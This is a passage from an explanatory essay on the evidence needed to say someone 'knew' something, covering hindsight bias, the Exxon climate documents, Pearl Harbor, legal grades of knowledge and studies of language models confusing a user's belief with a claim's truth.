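(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The writer has gone from 0.5 to 0.9 without any mistake in reasoning. The size of the change depends on both assumptions. If engineers who find such cracks estimate 0.9 in only two cases out of a hundred and 0.1 in the rest, a failure raises the probability that this engineer estimated 0.9 from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent. If her estimates have no connection with what happens, the failure is not evidence of what she estimated. Even when the writer's probability rises to 0.9, the writer has good reason to think only that she probably expected the failure,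 and "knew" would present that inference as a fact.

Suppose somebody finds the memo, and it gives a figure of 0.1. The probability that the engineer's confidence was 0.9 is now zero, and the failure can't raise it. Once a person's confidence is on record, the outcome is no further evidence of what it was. But if the writer has some reason to distrust the record, for example because the engineer may have toned down the figure to please her manager, her private opinion is uncertain again, and the failure is again some evidence of it.

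Several scholars have defended inferences of this kind. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, a paper on the law of evidence, distinguishes judging one's own earlier estimates from judging somebody else's, and argues that using the outcome can be rational in the second case. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* makes a similar argument for the first. In the typical experiment, a person gives a claim a 60 per cent chance, learns that it was true and later remembers having given it 70. If people can't remember the exact figure but have some trust in their own judgement, the outcome is a reason to guess higher. Fischhoff himself allowed that people can learn from outcomes. Someone who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, can properly raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in such wars after learning of another victory.

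A stronger defence concerns the evidence rather than the person. Someone can read every page of a record and still misjudge how strongly it points to a disaster. If they then learn that the disaster happened, they have reason to suspect that their estimate was too low. The legal essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues similarly that a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision, and that courts should sometimes let jurors consider the outcome.

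Suppose a writer thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a competent engineer would have put the risk of failure at 0.5, and a 4 in 5 chance that the right figure was 0.1. After a failure, the chance that 0.5 was right rises to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 56 per cent. The writer may now have a fair case that the engineer should have seen more danger, but that criticizes her for not expecting the failure. If her memo shows that she thought the spillway would probably hold, the outcome supports "she should have known" but not "she knew".

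### Convinced, and right in the end

Some people are sure of something that later turns out to be true, but have poor grounds for it. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued in 1991 that such people know. His example is a father who believes his son is innocent of a crime, despite overwhelming evidence against him, simply because it is his son. If the son turns out to be innocent, Sartwell argued, it is natural to say that the father "knew it all along". In his view knowledge is merely true belief, so "knew" needs no grounds, and we ask people for their reasons because that is usually the best way to find out whether a belief is true.

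Sackris and Beebe (2014), in *Is Justification Necessary for Knowledge?*, tested such cases on 352 Americans. One story was about Mickey, whose wife had cancer. Her doctors told him she had virtually no chance of surviving more than a few months, but he was convinced she would beat it, and she lived for more than 35 years. Some participants rated whether Mickey "knew all along" that she would survive. Others rated how likely her survival had been, given what he had to go on beforehand. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The other stories were about John, whose daughter is accused of murder and then cleared when the real murderer confesses, and Bob, a scientist who learns in heaven that his rejected theory about mobile phones and brain tumours was correct.

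| Story | "Knew all along" | How likely, on the earlier information |
|---|---|---|
| John's daughter is innocent | 4.43 | 3.62 |
| Mickey's wife survives | 4.50 | 2.94 |
| Bob's theory is correct | 5.20 | 4.17 |
| Bob's theory is correct, though his experiments were flawed | 4.82 | 3.79 |

People were more willing to say that these men had known than that their information had made them likely to be right. The comparison is rough, because the two scales had different labels and only the two averages for Bob's knowledge were reliably above neutral. Hindsight may also have raised the likelihood ratings. On that scale 3 meant "somewhat unlikely", which is milder than the doctors' judgment that there was virtually no chance, but no group rated the story without its ending.

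In another of Sackris and Beebe's stories, Jack bets on a horse that he has picked with his eyes closed, and it wins. The average rating for whether he knew it would win was 1.35, and participants mostly denied that he had even believed it. So people want someone to have been convinced, and not just right, before they say "he knew".

Gonnerman and colleagues wondered whether people who agree that Mickey "knew" are only describing things as he would. They first used a story about Brian, a ten-year-old who dreams that Pythagoras's theorem is true, believes it on that basis and then hears about it at school. When asked whether Brian "already knew" the theorem, 74.7 per cent of people agreed. In another group, which had to choose between "thought he already knew" and "really did already know", only 40.4 per cent chose the second. The gap was wider for Mickey and John. Asked the plain question,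 66.7 per cent agreed that Mickey had known and 81.8 per cent that John had. When people could answer instead that the characters "merely thought" they knew, only 25.9 per cent said that Mickey had known and 31.8 per cent that John had.

Those results fit protagonist projection, but two further experiments led the team to doubt it. In one, demons in a delusional student's head tell him who Canada's finance minister is. When the demons named the right man, 72.2 per cent of participants agreed that the student knew it, compared with 20.5 per cent when they named the wrong one. If participants had only been adopting the student's point of view, the truth should have made little difference, since he was equally sure each time. His grounds were equally worthless both times, so the gap in responses came from whether his belief was true.

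The last experiment compared beliefs that came from demons with beliefs that came from an esteemed professor. Offering "only thinks he knows" made more difference to the professor stories, though it should have made more difference to the demon stories, where the student plainly lacked grounds. Even a student who had learned a true fact from a good teacher scored slightly below neutral, at −0.49 on a scale from −7 to 7. So the contrasting option can both reveal what people really think and discourage them from crediting someone with ordinary knowledge, which is the error of under-attribution.

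Nolte, Rose and Turri, in *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification*, still think that perspective-taking explains most of these answers. Their story is about Andy, a father who believes his daughter is innocent despite strong evidence against her. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated "Andy knows that his daughter is innocent" 4.60, but rated the statement that the evidence justified his belief 2.77. When a new group of 105 people chose between "only thinks he knows" and "actually does know", 24.8 per cent chose actual knowledge. The professor stories make it hard to treat that figure as a measure of the ordinary concept alone, so whether everyday "know" requires good grounds is still open.

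Readers easily accept "He knew all along" when they have no other description to compare it with, and a summary usually gives them only one. Without settling whether Mickey knew, a writer can say "He was convinced all along, against the evidence, and he was right." That credits Mickey for his faith without implying that he had a reason the doctors lacked.

None of this helps with the dam, because Mickey was certain and the engineer was not. Ordinary readers seem to care most about confidence when they judge whether someone knew something. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues showed 1,295 Americans short descriptions of a man called Steve, varying his confidence, whether he was right and how good his reasons were. Making him uncertain cut the share of people who thought he knew by about 42 percentage points. Making his belief false cut it by about 18, and changing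 the quality of his reasons shifted it by 5 at most. When Steve was right and had strong reasons but was unsure, only about a quarter of participants thought he knew. So most readers who saw the engineer's figure of 1 in 10 would probably not say she knew the spillway would fail. Readers told only that "the company knew" will assume a confidence that she didn't have.

### When the outcome is harmful

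People are also more willing to say that someone knew about an outcome if it was bad. In *The epistemic side-effect effect*, Beebe and Buckwalter (2010) borrowed a well-known story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the programme helps the environment and everything else stays the same.

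The chairman hears the same kind of forecast from the same person in both versions, so he has equally good grounds in each. Yet on a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the claim that he knew the programme would harm the environment 2.25 on average, and the claim that he knew it would help 0.91. When Beebe and Jensen asked people to answer yes or no in 2012, 68 per cent said that he knew about the harm and 16 per cent that he knew about the benefit. The University of Warsaw's science news service, Serwis Naukowy UW, describes the assumption behind such answers as "if something went wrong, you probably knew it would".

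In their meta-analysis *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022) found that this difference was robust, though its size varied a great deal from study to study. The size depended partly on what kind of norm the action broke or followed, and on whether the question was about the person who acted or an onlooker. It did not depend on how likely the side effect was in the story, the language of the study or the wording of the question.

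One explanation is that "knew" means something slightly different when the outcome is harmful. People who say the chairman knew the programme would harm the environment may mean only that he knew it might. That is often enough for them to blame him, since someone who sees a possible harm ought to think about preventing it. Nobody has a similar duty to look out for possible benefits, so when the outcome is beneficial, people take the question literally and consider whether he could predict the result.

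If this explanation is right, many people who say "the company knew the spillway would fail" mean that somebody there knew it could. Readers can't tell which was meant, and some will think the managers were certain it would collapse and waited for it to happen. "The manager knew that the spillway could fail in a large flood, and did nothing" is true if the manager believed the memo and took no action, and it still describes a serious failure by the manager.

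## What evidence is enough to write that someone knew?

The record in the dam case is one memo, with one author, one known reader and a stated probability. Real disputes involve thousands of documents by people who disagreed with one another, and writers often use "knew" to sum up all those documents. The long arguments over Pearl Harbor and over Exxon and climate change are good tests of what such a record can support. Lawyers have also had to define "knew" exactly, because a prison sentence can depend on it.

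### Exxon and climate change

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had discussed global warming since the 1970s. Campaigners summed up the story as "#ExxonKnew", which leaves out what Exxon knew, and the two sides have filled this in differently. ExxonMobil (2015), the company's name since a 1999 merger, accused activists of wrongly suggesting that "definitive conclusions were reached decades ago". A spokesperson similarly said in the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023) that "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong". The company's critics mostly argue that its scientists understood the problem as well as anybody did at the time. Both sides could be right, because climate scientists were still unsure about a good deal in 1980.

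According to Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer (2015), James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the corporation's Management Committee in July 1977 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet and could eventually endanger humanity. According to the archive summary in Climate Files' *1978 Exxon Memo on Greenhouse Effect for Exxon Corporation Management Committee*, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1 to 3°C of warming. He also called for more research and thought there were five to ten years to do it. Exxon hired the chemical engineer Edward Garvey the next year to help with that research, and Garvey (2019) told Congress that the company had been concerned enough to commit to a significant effort.

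In September 1982, Roger Cohen, who directed one of Exxon's laboratories, wrote to head office that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged" that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by an average of 3.0°C, give or take 1.5. *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, a 2020 court filing on Exxon's behalf, reproduces the letter. Cohen noted that some scientists disagreed, including Reginald Newell of MIT, who had proposed that evaporation would hold down temperatures at the equator and so greatly reduce the warming. When Cohen's team added this effect to a simple climate model, the equator warmed less but the poles warmed more, and the global average stayed within the consensus range.

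In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners. The team digitised the graphs and compared each projected trend with the warming that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

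Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test. But a forecaster can understand the climate and still misjudge how much fuel people will burn, so a second test compared the warming per unit of extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. Twelve passed it. Some graphs contained several scenarios, so the team also counted each graph or table only once. By that count, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The headline range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these four results.

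The team also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no warming. If predicting no warming would have been wrong by 0.6°C and a projection was wrong by 0.2°C, the projection scores 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 67 per cent. The average for all 16 projections was also 67 per cent, and an earlier analysis of 18 academic and government projections had found an average of 69 per cent.

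These scores compare the projections with warming that came after the scientists made them. They show that the forecasts were good, but not how firmly anyone at Exxon believed them. How the forecasts looked at the time is better evidence of that. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the 18 independent ones averaged 0.19°C. The uncertainty was also similar, at ±21 per cent for Exxon and ±16 per cent for the others, and neither range included zero human-caused warming. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon "knew as much" as academic and government scientists, but that could be true even if both groups knew rather little.

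Scientific American reported the company's reply that its scientists were only keeping pace with climate research and had contributed to nearly 150 papers. In saying so, the company concedes most of the comparison. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) concentrates on who funded and organised the campaign against it. Two of the three researchers behind the 2023 study do have a stake, as they disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't change what Cohen wrote in 1982.

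The evidence for "knew" is strongest when the verb is followed by a fact about the person's own time. Exxon's scientists knew that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere, because they had the measurements. Cohen knew that most climate scientists expected substantial warming. "Feared" would be the wrong verb for either fact.

For the warming itself, "expected" is the safest verb. In 1982 Cohen's team expected that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. "Feared" would understate this, since people can fear even a remote chance. "Was warned" would also understate it, because it suggests that Exxon merely heard the information from outsiders, when its own staff had run the models. "Was warned" does suit the Management Committee in 1977, which heard Black's talk and left no published account of what its members thought of it.

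Some writers would go further and say that Cohen's team knew the world would warm, which is defensible because the error range excluded zero. But others at the company sounded less sure. A briefing for managers two months after Cohen's letter found "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and discussed the effects of a warming trend "should it occur". An Econlib essay argues that Exxon had real doubts.

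The date also matters. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate. Five years later, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels. "Exxon knew for decades" hides how the evidence changed between 1977, 1982 and 2000.

### How the lawyers quoted the documents

The attorney general of Massachusetts is suing ExxonMobil for deception, and Anderson listed passages that her office left out of its quotations. Some of his complaints are fair. Her office wrote that the company knew the effects of warming "might not be reversible", but the 1982 briefing reports "concern among some scientific groups" that they might not be. A manager who read it knew that some scientists feared this. Her office also cited a 1980 forecast as likening the effects to "nuclear holocaust or world famine",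 but in the forecast those words come from a workshop that judged the problem "not as significant" as either.

Another of the documents, a 1979 study, projected "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Anderson pointed out that a summer employee had written it. The study presented this projection as part of the most widely held theory and stressed how uncertain the climate models were. The study is evidence that the theory was circulating at Exxon, but weak evidence of what the company believed.

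Anderson's other complaints are weaker. Her office wrote that Exxon knew "major reductions" in fossil fuel use would be necessary to limit the effect. The briefing says almost exactly that, and none of the six passages Anderson adds contradicts it. He also quotes Cohen's remark that the consensus was "not unanimous", but omits the next paragraph, where Cohen's team tests the most serious objection and ends up agreeing with the consensus.

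In August 1981 a colleague drafted a note saying that the changes by 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic". Cohen agreed that this was the best guess for 2030, but replied that the note might be too reassuring, because the effects could later be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of humanity. The attorney general's office quoted the alarming half of his reply, and the company the reassuring half. "Cohen feared that warming would eventually be catastrophic" fits his whole reply. "Knew" would be too strong, and "Exxon expected no catastrophe" would leave out his objection.

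Any judgment about what someone knew may need revising as new documents come out. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reports that the attorney general's office has filed previously undisclosed documents about ExxonMobil's internal deliberations. The US Supreme Court also heard arguments in October 2026 on whether a similar case from Boulder, Colorado, can go ahead. According to *Supreme Court justices question Big Oil's bid to escape climate deception lawsuits* (2026), by the Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group, that case could move on to discovery, in which the companies would have to hand over more documents.

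### Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the attack could have surprised a government that was reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. She divided the intelligence into signals, which pointed to what Japan was going to do, and noise, which was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals but couldn't tell them from the noise until the attack showed which intelligence had mattered.

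In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers had translated the message by October. In hindsight the request looks like preparation for a bombing raid. But Tokyo was asking for reports on ships in other ports too, and some officers thought the request was ordinary spying.

A real signal can still fall far short of giving anyone knowledge. Suppose an analyst had thought there was a 2 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, that Japan would send such a request with probability 0.9 if it planned one, and with probability 0.3 if it didn't. After reading the message, the analyst should have put the chance at

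(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.06.

These figures are invented, but they show how the message could triple an analyst's estimate and still leave an attack on Pearl Harbor unlikely.

The evidence that war was close was much stronger. On 25 November, according to the diary of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, President Roosevelt told his advisers that Japan might attack as soon as the following Monday. Two days later the navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that an aggressive Japanese move was expected within days. It listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. "Washington knew that war was near" is a fair summary, although "expected" is more exact than "knew". These documents count against the claim that "Washington knew that Pearl Harbor would be attacked".

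In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for American intelligence officers, Northridge describes the Japanese fleet as "totally unsuspected". He recalls a military intelligence estimate from about that time that discussed possible huge fleet battles in the Pacific and Japanese cruiser raids on merchant ships off Panama, but didn't mention Japanese ships approaching Hawaii. He blames a stereotype of the Japanese as imitators who couldn't build good weapons or fly aircraft well. The stereotype persisted even though foreign military observers in China had seen Japanese forces fight skillfully.

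Northridge also describes a university professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend, and that the attack would almost certainly include a naval raid on Hawaii. The professor had no secret information, only the newspapers and his experience of Asia. He was right and had some grounds, but "predicted" describes this better than "knew", because if enough people make forecasts, somebody will usually be right. That same weekend, experts at a conference on "Peace in the Pacific" generally agreed that the United States had little or no prospect of fighting there.

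Some writers believe that much more was known, and the boldest say Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen to bring the country into the war. Robert Stinnett's *Day of Deceit* (1999) argues that American codebreakers were reading Japanese naval messages, that radio stations tracked the approaching carriers, and that Roosevelt was following a 1940 memo in which a naval officer, Arthur McCollum, listed eight ways to provoke Japan. Stimson's diary gives this theory some support, since it records a discussion of how to manoeuvre Japan into firing the first shot.

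Most historians reject the theory. The codebreakers had solved only a small part of the main naval code by December 1941, the Japanese carriers kept radio silence, and no record shows that Roosevelt saw McCollum's memo. The first shot mentioned in the diary could have come anywhere. On the evening of 6 December Roosevelt read most of a long Japanese message breaking off negotiations and said, in effect, "This means war." The officer who had brought it testified that Indochina was the only place he remembered anyone mentioning.

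Defenders of the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, argue a more modest and stronger case, that Washington held important information and didn't share it. Nobody sent either man the Honolulu message, for example. A writer can therefore say that some officials in Washington knew of Tokyo's interest in the harbour and that the commanders did not, without implying that anyone knew of the plan.

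Wohlstetter has critics on the other side too. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that the United States lacked the intelligence it needed, because no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, even "missed the signals" overstates the evidence the analysts had.

### Grades of knowledge in law

Criminal lawyers need finer distinctions than "knew" and "didn't know". The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state laws published in 1962, sets out four states of mind. The table applies them to a harmful result, using the dam manager as an example.

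| State of mind | What it requires | The dam manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Having the result as a conscious aim | Wanted the spillway to fail |
| Knowledge | Being aware that the result is practically certain | Was practically certain that leaving the slab unrepaired would make it fail |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Accepted the figure of 1 in 10 and ignored it without good reason |
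| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | Never considered the danger, though any competent manager would have |

The code has a different rule for facts that already exist. A person counts as knowing that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. If the manager strongly suspected that the slab was cracked and left the inspection report unopened to avoid finding out, the manager could count as knowing about the cracks. But the code still requires practical certainty about the future failure, and a 1 in 10 risk is far below that.

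The philosophers Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in 1994 that people who avoid finding something out don't know it, even if they are sometimes as much to blame as people who do. A writer doesn't have to decide whether this is right, because "suspected that the slab was cracked and left the report unopened" is more informative than "knew" and at least as damning.

Ordinary readers also struggle to tell knowledge from recklessness. In a 2011 study, Francis Shen and colleagues gave mock jurors short descriptions of crimes. The jurors were fairly good at recognising purpose and negligence but often confused knowledge with recklessness. Readers of a news summary may well make the same mistake, so someone who saw a risk and ignored it can end up with a reputation for having known.

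"Should have known" describes a standard that a person failed to meet. It doesn't attribute any belief to them, and on its own it usually suggests that they didn't know. Lawyers often allege that a defendant "knew or should have known" of a danger, and they can prove this by establishing either half. A summariser who shortens this to "knew" keeps the more serious accusation and drops the alternative. The mistake is worse after a verdict, because the jury may have accepted only that the defendant should have known.

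### Fraud by hindsight

American courts call one kind of argument from the outcome "fraud by hindsight". Judge Henry Friendly used the phrase for the complaint in *Denny v. Barber* (1978), in which a shareholder of the bank Chase Manhattan accused its directors of hiding problems with its loans. The shareholder had mostly taken disclosures from later annual reports and alleged that the bank should have made them in earlier ones. But a loss in the 1975 accounts doesn't show what the directors knew in 1973. To show that, the shareholder needed evidence from 1973, such as a report the directors had received.

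Other courts adopted the phrase, and Congress strengthened the rule in 1995. Investors who sue for fraud must now state facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant meant to deceive or was at least reckless. They usually must do this before they can demand the company's internal documents.

Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort (2004) found in *Fraud by Hindsight* that judges used the phrase mainly to dismiss complaints that looked weak. They seldom examined how hindsight bias might be affecting a case, although the doctrine sounds like a remedy for it. These dismissals spare courts many poor lawsuits, but they can also end a good one before anybody has seen the memos that would show what the directors knew. A judge who dismisses all hindsight will also miss cases where a sudden collapse soon after cheerful statements is evidence that somebody was lying, as it sometimes is.

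Friendly's rule is sound for writers too, but a dismissed complaint doesn't show that the directors didn't know. A writer would be wrong to say "A court found that the directors did not know" if the court found only that the shareholder hadn't alleged enough.

### When a company knows what nobody in it knows

To say that a company or government knew something is to make a claim about people in it. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so "the company knew that the slab was cracked" would be legally correct as soon as the engineer had the inspection results. In ordinary prose, though, readers will take it to mean that the people in charge knew.

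Some courts have gone further and combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that. The bank should have reported the withdrawals but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second and another a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court upheld this, reasoning that large organisations shouldn't escape responsibility by dividing up their work. It also pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, and some lawyers think that evidence was the real basis for the decision.

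In 2010 another appeals court, in a case about false claims for government money, refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way. It worried that a company could be liable for fraud when no employee had known that a claim was false. Under the 1987 approach, the dam company might have "known" that a record flood was heading for a cracked spillway, although its forecaster had never heard of the cracks. Writing that the company "knew" hides its actual failure, which was that it had no way of connecting the two facts.

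Sometimes an organisation does combine information that its members hold separately. A firm with 60,000 staff knows what it pays each of them, although no one person could list every salary, because its payroll system combines the figures and the firm acts on them every month. Groups can also adopt a view formally. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, which can happen even if some of them privately disagree. If the dam company's board had recorded in its minutes that "the spillway could fail in a large flood", the board would have held that view in Gilbert's sense.

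"The company knew" is easiest to defend when the company had brought the information together, or when its leaders had accepted it. In other cases, naming people is more accurate. "Exxon's climate scientists expected warming, and one of them told the Management Committee in 1977" is more informative than "Exxon knew", and it doesn't weaken criticism of the company.

### Received, read and believed

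A document in somebody's files doesn't prove that they read it. In *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, the covering letter for the 1982 briefing, Glaser (1982) says that the material had gone out widely to Exxon management. The distribution list has 15 names, and the surviving copy is marked with one of them, H. N. Weinberg, and date-stamped three days after the letter. This is good evidence that the briefing reached his office, but no evidence that he read the page on melting ice. A name on the title page isn't proof either. The 1980 forecast lists Henry Shaw and P. P. McCall as authors, but Shaw explains in his covering note that McCall hadn't yet had a chance to review the draft.

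In a more extreme case, American radio operators had intercepted many coded Japanese naval messages by December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Navy codebreakers found clues to the attack when they finally worked through a batch of these messages in 1945 and 1946. It would be wrong to write that the navy knew in 1941 what the messages said, even though it had some that pointed to the attack.

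A reply, a note in the margin or a decision that makes sense only if the person had understood the document is better evidence that they read it. Cohen's comments on the 1981 draft show that he had read it closely and disagreed with part of it. After Black's talk to the Management Committee, several people asked for the text, which suggests that they had listened. In the dam case, the manager's initials on the memo would show little more than that the manager had received it. A note asking what the repair would cost would be much better evidence that the manager had read the memo and taken the danger seriously.

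## Can language models tell knowing from believing?

To summarise who knew what, a language model has to understand that "knew" in the record implies that what follows is true, while "believed" does not. Researchers have tested whether models grasp this difference, mostly with short sentences about everyday facts.

### When a user's belief is false

The best-known test is KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Evaluation, which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user has just said so. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when X was true, but only 64.4 per cent when X was false.

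That early version covered 15 models, and the final paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6 per cent. But the newer models correctly judged whether a statement was true or false about 91 per cent of the time.

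James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth rather than answering "10 per cent".

Models handled other people's beliefs much better, though, and those are the beliefs that a summary of events describes. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", a false belief lowered the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6 per cent, but the older models' by 15.5 per cent. So by 2025 a good model that had read "the board believed that the spillway was sound" could nearly always confirm that the board believed it, even though the board was wrong.

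Suzgun and colleagues also found that models did not reliably apply the rule that knowledge requires truth. People don't always follow this rule either, as the sentence about stress and ulcers shows, but a model should still apply it to a plain sentence such as "the engineer knew that the slab was cracked".

KaBLE's percentages are a poor guide to the models people use today, because all the models tested are now old. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* (2025) lists o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1 among the newer ones. Their makers had released all four by early 2025 and have since replaced them.

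### Answering a different question

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) attribute the failure to "task confusion", in which a model asked whether the user believes a claim instead answers whether the claim is true. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the task "Do I believe that X?", trying 18 expressions, including "believe".

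The wording made a large difference. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", average accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

Task confusion would explain the reversal. Suppose a user seriously doubts a false claim and asks, "Do I seriously doubt it?" A model that checks the claim instead of the user's attitude finds reason for doubt and says yes, which happens to be right. If the user doubts a true claim, the same model finds no reason for doubt and wrongly says no.

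Users' stated confidence affected the models' accuracy only at the top of the scale. When users said they were 0 to 80 per cent confident, the five largest models were right at least 73 per cent of the time for both true and false claims. At 100 per cent confidence, their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points. Models were especially bad at acknowledging the beliefs of people who were completely sure of something false, whom a writer would describe as "convinced".

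The models' written reasoning shows the confusion. One user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the user did not suppose this. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify 9,000 such answers, and 42.9 per cent mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest.

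That comparison doesn't prove that checking causes the errors, because some prompts may both invite checking and be harder to answer. So Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3 per cent with no instruction about checking. It fell to 37.2 per cent when the instructions required fact-checking and rose to 80.7 per cent when they forbade it. The models could therefore do the task, but usually only when the instructions made it clear.

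The instruction that forbade checking also told the model to answer "about the user's stated belief", so some of the improvement may have come from a clearer question. People don't normally say they believe something and then ask a stranger whether they believe it, and a listener might reasonably guess that they want to know whether it's true. KaBLE's task therefore partly measures how a model interprets an odd request.

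The average also hides large differences between models. The table gives each model's accuracy for "I believe", with "yes" as the first option.

| Model | True claims (%) | False claims (%) | False claims, checking forbidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
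| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

The numbers in the names are sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Three of the Qwen models have gaps of 57 to 61 points, and without them the average gap would be about 14 instead of 28. In these results the weakness is mostly in small models, counting the 35B-A3B model as small because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had a gap of 34 points in 2024, while Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, has a gap of 17. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed commercial models, so their results don't show how large the gap is in the leading models of late 2026.

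They also tried to fix the problem inside the models, by reducing each model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent, and the model remained nearly as good at judging whether the claims were true. The change barely helped the other nine models, and made one of them worse.

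### From a user's belief to a historical one

Task confusion could matter when a model reports people's past beliefs, though this is an inference, because Nguyen and Salim tested only beliefs that users stated about themselves. Suppose the dam company's board recorded in its minutes that the spillway was sound. If a user asks whether the board believed this, a model that checks the claim itself will find that the spillway failed and may answer no, which would make an honest mistake look like a cover-up.

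The confusion could also lead a model to credit people with foresight they didn't have. The engineer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10, so she doubted that the spillway would fail. If a user asks whether she doubted it, a model that checks whether the spillway failed, rather than what she believed, may say she had no doubt. The closest evidence for this comes from the "seriously doubt" results, where models correctly confirmed a user's doubt 69.1 per cent of the time when the doubted claim was false, but only 54.4 per cent when it was true.

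Most of the other questions can't reveal this kind of error. If a user believes something true, the right answer to both "Do I believe it?" and "Is it true?" is "yes", so a model that confuses the two questions still answers correctly.

Models may have less trouble with historical beliefs. The newer models tested in KaBLE had little difficulty with other people's false beliefs, and a historical question usually makes clear that the user is asking about the past. But KaBLE states each belief outright, so a model only has to repeat it. Historical records seldom do, so a model often has to infer the belief, and what it knows about the outcome can more easily influence its answer.

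### What "thinks" suggests to a model

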